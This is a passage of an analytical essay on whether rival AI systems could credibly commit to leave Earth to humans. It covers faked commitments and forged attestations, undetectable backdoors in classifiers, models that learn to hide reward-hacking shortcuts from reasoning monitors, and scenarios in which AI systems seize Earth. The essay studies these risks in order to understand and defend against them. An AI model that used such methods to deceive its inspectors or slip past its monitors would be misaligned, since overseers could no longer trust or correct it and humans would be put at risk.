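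## Could a commitment be faked?

Independent computers and telescopes would help humans only if the commitment they checked was genuine. An AI system might pass inspection without ever having bound itself. A fake commitment is deceptive from the start, unlike one that a system makes honestly and later abandons or outgrows.

Suppose A offers to put all its mining craft under a control program that keeps them away from Earth, and gives B a copy of the program to inspect. A could cheat in four ways.

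| Fake | What A does | What B finds when it inspects the program |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Shows one program and runs another | A sound program that controls nothing |
| Hidden exception | Runs the program it showed, which breaks the rule in one rare case | Good behaviour in every case B tries |
| Rigged surroundings | Runs an honest program, but has already launched other craft or tampered with sensors | An honest program |
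| Loophole | Runs an honest program that enforces a badly worded rule | A program that does exactly what the text requires |

A could fake a commitment by running a different program from the one B approved, or by hiding an exception in the program before B approves it. These fakes need different defences. Checking which program is running would expose the substitution but not the hidden exception, because A would still be running the program B approved.

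### Forged signatures

The main defence against substitution is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running. The cryptography must make it too hard for A to write a second program with the same fingerprint, and too hard for anyone but the chip to produce the chip's signature. Nobody has proved that either task is hard, but cryptographers trust an algorithm when skilled people have tried for years to break it and failed.

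AI models have begun to find flaws that those people missed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start.

According to the statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public. They also don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of taking several more years.

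The statement doesn't mention attestation, and whether the discovery affects a particular chip depends on the chip's algorithm. But the discovery shows that a widely used algorithm can have an unnoticed flaw. Until someone reports such a flaw, inspectors can't tell a forged signature from a real one. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government what they had found, but an AI system that discovered how to forge its own chips' signatures would gain more by keeping the method secret.

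Chips could sign each statement with two algorithms based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing during the life of the reserve, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The rivals would also need a way to replace an algorithm once someone broke it, which could be difficult if it was built into chips on distant spacecraft.

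### Exceptions that no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and can later trigger with a particular input. Random testing is a poor way to find one. If one input in a trillion triggers the backdoor, a billion random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Examining the weights would not always reveal a backdoor to B, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application to get whatever decision it wants.

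One of their theorems applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. If secure digital signatures exist, an inspector who can run the model but not look inside it has no feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some of the altered inputs would not help the inspector make new ones. Backdoors of this type can also survive further training, so the bank couldn't count on removing one by training the model a little more.

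Their stronger result covers inspectors who have the complete model and its training data. They still can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two particular training methods, not for modern AI systems in general:

- For a method called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.
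- For simple networks with one hidden layer, it assumes that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many measured quantities. Its difficulty is in turn linked to that of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

In both cases, the cheat follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and controls only the random numbers that the method uses.

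These theorems apply to any inspector with a feasible amount of computing power. A superintelligent B would do no better than a human auditor unless it could solve the underlying mathematical problems. Two rivals of equal ability might therefore still be unable to check each other. Breaking a signature scheme would let A forge attestations, but it might also let B find a backdoor that relied on the same scheme.

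The theorems are about classifiers, whereas a powerful AI system also plans and acts. But its control program might well contain a classifier, such as one that judges whether a flight plan threatens Earth. If A had planted a backdoor in that classifier, A could get a plan to mine Earth classified as harmless by altering the plan slightly.

Some backdoors are easier to defend against. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples with false labels to the training data, and the model learns a hidden rule from them. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker can feasibly plant such a rule, a defender can feasibly recover it. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model either.

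Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights supported this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when learning it was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

This wouldn't help B much against A. B would need examples of inputs that trigger the betrayal, and a system that plans to betray B only once provides none in advance. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who set the weights directly or control the randomness in training, and A's maker could do both. The proof is more relevant to a joint enforcer, if one rival could tamper only with the labels in the enforcer's training data.

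### Removing an exception without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that does arithmetic. Suppose it adds and subtracts numbers, keeps only the last two digits, and answers 15% of questions wrongly, with the errors scattered at random. A user who wants 37 + 45 can avoid asking for it directly:

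1. The user picks a random number, such as 68.
2. The program calculates 37 + 68, which gives 05, and 45 − 68, which gives 77.
3. The program adds 05 and 77, which gives 82. The 68 has cancelled out, so this is the answer to the original question.

All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right. The user never finds out which questions the program gets wrong.

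Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods can remove backdoors from a model when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as a weighted sum, a polynomial or a short sequence of yes-or-no questions. For sums and polynomials, the defender runs the model on random inputs that look ordinary and combines the answers, rather than relying on its answer to the input that the attacker prepared. The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights, but must make some assumptions about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

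The methods would apply to only part of an Earth reserve. The dimming caused by many solar collectors is roughly a sum of small contributions, so a defender might be able to clean a model that estimates it. But physicists could calculate the dimming without that model, and nobody has a function for calculating political influence.

The 2024 methods also need correct answers that don't depend on the attacker. The question of how much light a collector blocks has such an answer, but what A will do once it has an overwhelming advantage depends on A, so B has no independent answer to compare with the model's.

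The attacker in the 2024 paper chooses the input but not the task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a related game in which the attacker chooses the task and the input is random. They found that defence was possible in some cases and impossible in others. A would have more freedom than either attacker, because it could shape its own aims and choose when to betray B.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

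Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, so B could ask to read A's. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a model reading another model's reasoning could detect cheating on programming tasks far better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could even be weaker than the model it was reading. But models rewarded for satisfying such a monitor learned, after heavy training, to hide their intentions and continue cheating.

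Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar case. A small training run that was not part of any released model penalized shortcuts, meaning ways to get a good score without properly doing the task. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

During the run, the model's use of terms related to such shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the beginning. An inspector who counted only the terms would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

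In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

Models can also learn to write misleading reasoning even when nobody penalises honest admissions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models learned to cheat during training. When training also penalised them for drifting too far from their original behaviour, they still cheated, but their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem.

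If B finds a plan to attack Earth in A's written reasoning, it should therefore take that seriously, but it should not be very reassured if it finds none. A's makers might have rewarded it for sounding trustworthy, in which case its reasoning would look much the same whether or not it meant to keep its promise.

### Honest programs in dishonest arrangements

Even if B could read A's intentions perfectly, B might miss something outside A. In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others an accurate picture of one's intentions and future behavior, but acknowledges a gap in this definition. A system could describe itself accurately but not mention a process it had started earlier that now runs separately. It might not even know about such a process. If A's maker had secretly sent out a second AI system, A would honestly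 deny that the second system existed.

Tampering with A's surroundings could also make an honest promise dangerous. Suppose A's program leaves Earth alone as long as B does, and seizes it if B breaks the agreement. If someone rigged A's sensors to report a breach that never happened, A would seize Earth in good faith. B would not have discovered the problem by inspecting A's program, because the program itself had no fault.

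Leskelä thinks it would be impossibly strict to require that neither side hide anything relevant, because even a tiny difference in what they know could matter. The rivals could instead agree on a list of things to declare, such as spacecraft, factories and other AI systems they had created. They would then have to check the list for omissions.

A commitment can have a loophole even if its full text is public. Suppose A promises to keep the average sunlight reaching Earth in each century within 0.1% of normal. A could then block all sunlight for 36 days in a century without breaking its promise.

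B has selfish reasons to look for a substitution or a hidden exception, since either could give A an advantage over B. But if B noticed a loophole that harmed only humans, it might still sign, because it could use the loophole too.

### How reassuring is a passed test?

Suppose B initially thinks that A is equally likely to be bound by its promise or faking it. B has a test that a system with a real commitment always passes and a faker passes 10% of the time. Out of 200 systems like A, 100 would be bound and would all pass. The other 100 would be fakers, and 10 of them would pass. Since 100 of the 110 systems that pass are bound, B can be about 91% confident that A is bound if it passes.

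In general, if p is the initial probability that A is bound and f is the probability that a faker passes,

confidence after a pass = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

B's final confidence depends on its starting estimate. If B initially gave A only a 10% chance of being bound, the same pass would raise that to just 53%.

If three independent rivals each start with even odds of being bound and all pass the test, the chance that all three are bound is 0.91³, or about 75%, compared with 91% for a single rival. That leaves about a one-in-four chance that at least one is faking, and one may be enough to break the reserve. The table shows how the result depends on the test.

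| Chance that a faker passes | Confidence that one rival is bound | Confidence that all three are bound | Confidence that all ten are bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 67% | 30% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 91% | 75% | 39% |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 91% |

If fakers always pass the test, B's confidence stays at 50%. This would happen if every faker had a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022, and testing was B's only way to look for it.

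B may need much less confidence in A's commitment than humans do. In the original Earth game, B gets 100 if it respects Earth and A is bound to do the same, but 99 if it respects Earth and A is faking. If B seizes Earth regardless of what A does, it gets 99.5. B therefore does better by relying on A whenever it is more than 50% confident that A's commitment is real. At 91% confidence, B would have good reason to accept the agreement, but humans would face a 9% chance of losing the planet.

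B would be more careful if betrayal could destroy it. If relying on a faker left B with nothing instead of 99, B would need to be at least 99.5% confident that the commitment was genuine. Starting from even odds, it would need a test that no more than about one faker in 200 could pass. Such high stakes are more likely early on, when neither side has had long to develop good tests.

### Could better inspection solve the problem?

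B could repeat the test. If a faker has a 10% chance of passing each time, independently of earlier results, a second pass raises B's confidence from 91% to 99%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. But a 10% pass rate could instead mean that one faker in ten has a trick the test can't expose. That faker would pass every time, so further passes would leave B's confidence at 91%.

Surprise checks would help if A ran an unapproved program on and off over a long period. If A ran it 1% of the time, 300 attestations at random moments would have about a 95% chance of catching it. They wouldn't help if A planned to switch programs only once, when it attacked.

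Several inspectors might find more than a single inspector would. Leskelä points out that even systems of roughly equal ability can notice details that others miss, because they have different strengths and histories. Inspectors with opposed interests are also less likely to cover for one another. Using several inspectors protects humans only if at least one of them would lose something if humans lost Earth, and it doesn't help against a backdoor that none of them can detect.

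Rivals could also prevent some backdoors by supervising the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that several parties could together generate the random numbers used in training, which would work as long as at least one of them was honest. The trainer would then prove that it had followed the agreed method with those numbers. If A, B and humans trained a joint enforcer this way, none of them could plant a backdoor by rigging the random numbers.

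Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training. The parties would also have to agree on the training method, which is harder if only one of them has the expertise to design it. Supervised training would probably come too late for an AI system that already existed. Its rivals would have to replace it or confine it to actions that a jointly trained program had approved.

Simpler systems are easier to check, but a small network isn't necessarily safe. Goldwasser and colleagues described an undetectable backdoor in a network with a single hidden layer. It would be more useful for A's control program to be simple enough that A could prove what it does for every possible input, as Claude proved that software libraries wouldn't crash. A correct proof would rule out any exception to the rule it covered. B could refuse to trust any control program without such a proof, so A would have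 to choose a design that made one possible.

Leskelä warns that even if a commitment device looks simple and reliable, the intelligent system that set it up can arrange its surroundings to get round it. Rivals could, as Leskelä suggests, combine methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses, though this works less well if all the methods take a lot of resources.

A combination of checks may be only as good as its weakest check, because A can choose how to cheat. Suppose B's checks let through 1% of substitutions, 1% of hidden exceptions and 30% of rigged surroundings. A faker that knew this would rig its surroundings. Starting from even odds, B could then be only 77% confident that the commitment was real after A passed every check. If B assumed that fakers chose among the three methods at random, it would wrongly be about 90% confident.

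## Would the commitment last as the parties change?

Suppose A and B both mean their promises to leave Earth alone, and each has inspected the other's promise and is right to trust it. The reserve could still fail later, as A and B change and new systems appear. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the reserve has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk could be no more than about 1 in 9,500.

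Patell and Guest point out that a country facing a stronger rival might need reassurance only until it catches up. But humans are unlikely to catch up with AI systems, so they would need the reserve for as long as they lived on Earth.

### Successors that never promised anything

Suppose A promises never to send mining craft to Earth, then builds a more capable system, A2, and gives it the fleet. If A2 sends the fleet to Earth, A has technically kept its word. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on AI agents that promise what they can't deliver, cites a standard result that one agent cannot directly commit another. For example, an assistant that tells a customer "a colleague will call you back" has made a worthless promise if it can't assign the call.

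A is better placed than that assistant, because it designs A2 and can build the promise into it. The proposed remedy is a clause that each system must pass on to its successor. In Patell and Guest's version, an AI system refuses to help create any successor that lacks the same guarantee. If A is bound and every handover works, A2 and every later system will be bound too.

The handovers would have to be extremely reliable. If each one has a 99.9% chance of preserving the clause, the clause has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 handovers. A system that replaced itself every month would reach 1,000 handovers in about 83 years. At each handover, it would also have to check a successor more capable than itself.

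The clause also needs to define "successor". If the definition covers only A's own later versions, A can give its designs to a system that has promised nothing. If it covers everything A helps to create, A may be unable to publish research or sell chips. A could also rewrite itself so gradually that no single change would count as creating a new system.

Patell and Guest warn that the clause would carry major risks even if it worked. Researchers often consider the ability to change an AI system's goals necessary for preventing accidents, and the clause would deliberately suppress that ability. The clause would also pass down a bad principle as reliably as a good one. If a reserve's founders banned something that humans later needed, every later system would inherit the ban and refuse to build a successor without it.

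### Owners who can retrain their systems

While a company or state still controls A, a little further training could remove A's promise. The owner might have no such plan today and form one later. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In standard models of signalling, a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way, but governments replace their officials, and officials' aims can change once overwhelming power is within reach. No official has ever had as much power as advanced AI might give, so an official's record of restraint is weak evidence of how they would use that power.

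Patell and Guest suggest some mild remedies for the United States. It could set a public procedure for changing the documents that define how its AI models should behave, audit any removal of a guarantee, and let only a few people use models that lack a guarantee. A government determined to break its promise could still do so, but it would take longer and more people would witness it.

A stronger remedy is hardware that the owner can't alter, such as chips that run a model only if both the owner and its rivals have signed its weights. A partial precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on many nuclear weapons that prevents anyone from firing them without authorisation. Patell and Guest note that these locks restrain individuals, not the military as a whole. They show that a state can bind its officers, which is easier than binding itself.

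With such chips, the owner would need its rivals' consent to repair its own system. If A started to behave dangerously in a way the promise didn't cover, its makers might not be able to correct it in time, and a rival that would benefit from the damage might be slow to sign. If A had escaped its owner, it would control its own training, so the chips would have to withstand tampering by A itself.

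### Cancelling the promise by agreement

A and B could end the reserve without breaking their promises by agreeing to cancel them. People who sign a contract can usually release each other from it, and A and B made their promises to each other. In the Earth game, each would gain slightly by replacing the reserve with an agreed partition. A program equilibrium only ensures that neither can gain by changing its program alone, so A and B could run flawless copy-matching programs for a century and then agree to replace both at once.

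The two systems would agree to cancel the reserve only if their original reason for creating it had weakened. Perhaps humans once controlled factories that the systems needed, and no longer do. Or perhaps A cared about humans and gave B something in exchange for leaving Earth alone. If A stops caring, dividing Earth is worth more to the two systems together than keeping the reserve, so they can cancel it and share the gain. Because both agree to the change, there is no breach for either to punish.

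A human veto could prevent this. Each program would accept an amendment only if it carried a human signature. But A or B could bribe, blackmail or persuade whoever held the signing key. Humans could make this harder by splitting the key among 100 people and requiring 67 of them to sign, but then 34 people could block a repair that everyone else wanted.

The veto also works only if A and B can't replace the programs that require the signature. If they control all the hardware, they can install programs that don't require it. So humans would still need to have something A and B want, or a third system willing to defend the veto.

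### Newcomers

A company, a government or a breakaway part of an existing AI system might create a new system, C, that has promised nothing. C might take Earth, and it could also undermine the promises A and B made. Each agreed to hold back as long as the other did. If C starts seizing Earth's factories, A and B may both decide that they will fall behind unless they join in.

A and B could agree to stop anyone from building a powerful AI system that doesn't accept the reserve. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) conclude that a dominant institution would have to do two things to stay in power: control access to very destructive weapons, and prevent unauthorised travel to parts of space it didn't govern, where settlers could build a rival civilisation. It might also have to restrict some ideas or technologies, though they think this is fairly unlikely.

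Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of giving every person a full-time AI watcher. In 2022, renting processors with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But they expect computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer, and think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

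For an Earth reserve, the expense of watching for new AI systems may matter less than the intrusion on the people living there. New systems would be most likely to come from Earth, where people would still have chips, factories and engineers. A and B would therefore want to inspect the data centres of people whose self-government they had promised to respect. Humans could do the policing themselves and share the results, but if they missed a hidden data centre, A and B would have a strong reason to send their own inspectors. A and B would also have to watch each other, because either could secretly help to build a newcomer that wasn't bound by the promise.

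### Rules that misfire and rules that need a judge

A reserve might also fail because of something its designers didn't foresee. Suppose it bars A's craft from coming within ten million kilometres of Earth, and astronomers then discover an asteroid that A could deflect only inside that limit. If A follows the rule, the asteroid hits Earth. The Sun is a slower threat because it is gradually getting brighter. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that the Sun's evolution will kill all plants and animals on Earth in one to two billion years. A giant sunshade might delay this, but a permanent ban on shading the Sun would prevent AI systems from building one.

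Better verification doesn't solve this problem. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system much like Omohundro's provable contracts and shows that the agreed constraints hold at every moment, even if the AI agent is trying to break them. But the agent's proof covers only the cases its model of the world allows, and the system enforces only what the parties agreed. If they agreed on the ten-million-kilometre limit and forgot about asteroids, the system would follow the contract and reject A's plan to save Earth from one.

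A more flexible rule might let A approach Earth "to prevent a catastrophe", but somebody would have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. If A decided, it could intervene in a human war, or after an election whose result it disliked. If B decided, it could demand something in return for its approval. If humans decided, they might be too slow, or A might influence their decision.

Giving people the power to intervene doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it. An override can also make a commitment less credible, since a rival may believe in automatic retaliation only if nobody can stop it. Hammond and colleagues suggest developing AI systems that can renegotiate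 their commitments fairly when circumstances change. In a reserve, however, A and B could use renegotiation to release each other from their commitments.

Rigid rules, such as a ban on firing weapons at cities, suit the parts of a reserve where a breach would be irreversible and exceptions are hard to imagine. Rules about sunlight, spacecraft and political influence are more likely to need a judge, and whoever controls the judge can change what the reserve protects.

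### Could one interpreter last for millions of years?

Finnveden and colleagues propose a judge whose standards would stay fixed. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human. They argue that an institution run by such systems could preserve and pursue a detailed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

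The institution would need to store its values without errors. Suppose it keeps three copies, and any given bit has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming wrong in each copy between checks. If the institution always uses the majority value, it reads a bit incorrectly only when that bit is wrong in at least two copies, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. It could keep the copies far apart so that no local disaster would destroy them all, and replace any that failed.

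A stored text still needs interpreting, so the institution would also store a mind that understands it. Whenever a difficult question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of that mind. The copy would have had little chance to change its values, because it wouldn't have spent centuries at work. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

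The fresh copy would still have to learn about the world as it was by then, and this could affect its judgement. If most people existed as software in the year 3000, for example, the interpreter would have to decide whether they were the "humans" whose property the reserve protects. The institution could start several copies, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and compare their answers. If the answers depended on the order, or if a less informed copy was sure that a better-informed one had broken a basic rule, the institution would have reason to suspect that values had drifted. It would also regularly reset and test the AI systems that did its everyday work.

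If the copies couldn't agree, the institution could choose an option that was imperfect but not disastrous, and avoid similar questions in future. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technology so that new questions rarely arose. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. They are more confident that the institution could store its values and defend itself than that AI systems would keep pursuing those values. A civilisation that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

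### What if no power is dominant?

In their argument about defence, Finnveden and colleagues assume that one institution, or a coalition acting as one, has uncontested military and economic power. Other parts of the plan also become harder without that power.

| Part of the plan | With one dominant institution | Among rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the text | It keeps many copies | Each rival keeps copies and compares them with the others' |
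| Consulting the original interpreter | It follows its own interpreter | All must accept the same interpreter, even when it rules against them |
| Using AI systems that are slower but easier to check | It can ban faster ones | A rival with faster systems pulls ahead |
| Halting technology | It can stop everyone | A rival that stops alone falls behind |
| Suppressing challengers | Its forces vastly outnumber theirs | The strongest challenger may be another party to the agreement |

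For example, suppose B doubles its industry every year, while A uses only thoroughly tested systems and grows by 80% a year. If they start out equal, B will be nearly three times as large as A after ten years. A would have to give up some of its safeguards or accept that it might soon be unable to punish B.

Finnveden and colleagues assume dominance to show that stability is feasible in at least one situation, but they don't claim that dominance is necessary. They think values might stabilize by default once all major technologies had been invented. But the reserve would be most at risk long before then, while Earth still held most industry.

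Forethought extends the argument to two countries with no dominant power above them. The two countries could make a lasting treaty if each could verify that all military and police AI systems on both sides would uphold it. Forethought thinks future advances in interpretability could make this verification possible in principle. If A and B did the same, they would in effect become a dominant coalition. They could then protect the reserve against newcomers but could still cancel it together.

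Rivals might also reach a stable balance if defence became much easier than attack. Forethought thinks this could happen between star systems, in which case whoever first settled each one might keep it indefinitely. Such a balance could preserve an agreed division of the galaxy, but it might leave Earth more exposed. An AI system that held the rest of the Solar System could seize Earth and then easily defend itself against any rival that came from another star to punish it.

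### What would hold rivals to a grand deal?

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that rivals might make before they know which of them will win. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would have 1. Each country values resources on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. Each would therefore value the gamble as much as a guaranteed 100 units, but an equal split would give each 5,000.

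If p is the chance that the United States would win, the surplus left after giving each country just enough to accept a deal is

10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

This is 98% of all the resources when the odds are even, 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and about 9% when it has a 99% chance. The countries therefore have the most to gain from agreeing early.

An early deal could help Earth because, if A cared about humans, it could ask for a reserve as part of the deal, and B would give up very little compared with what it gained from the rest. But the deal would have to last after the winner became clear. In the example, the stronger country could then take 10,000 units instead of keeping 5,000, which is the usual problem of shifting power. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often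 broken their earlier deals.

Forethought considers several ways to hold the stronger side to its word. In one, rivals would grow in step and punish small breaches before they became decisive. This works only if each side can observe the other's strength and cares enough about future cooperation, and if no single breach is enough to win. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty applied a similar idea by limiting defences against nuclear missiles, so that each side remained vulnerable to the other. But a rival might develop a decisive technology in secret.

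Rivals could also make shorter promises. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. A reserve could run for 20 years at a time. But each new agreement would reflect the current balance of power, and the parties might race to strengthen their positions before the old one expired. Humans would probably have less to bargain with each renewal.

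Each side could also give authority to AI systems that would retaliate in proportion to any breach, or that would damage their own side if it broke the deal. The other side would still have to verify that these systems worked as described. Rivals could build a joint enforcer, or gradually merge as members of the European Union did when they combined their trade policies and many of their currencies. Forethought notes that the parties could combine these methods. It is unsure whether such a high-stakes deal is possible, but is more hopeful than not.

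These methods would do more to protect a division of space than to protect Earth. Growing in step would keep A and B able to punish each other but wouldn't give either a reason to do so on behalf of humans. If A and B merged completely, no rival would be left to object. Forethought also suggests that parties could agree to void a deal if a future AI model judged that they had been unwise to make it. This might protect people from rash agreements, but it would also let A and B abandon the reserve if the model considered only their interests.

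A and B could tie the two parts of the deal together by making their division of space void if either broke the reserve. Each would then risk its share of the galaxy by seizing Earth. This would strongly deter either from acting alone, but A and B could still agree to delete the clause.
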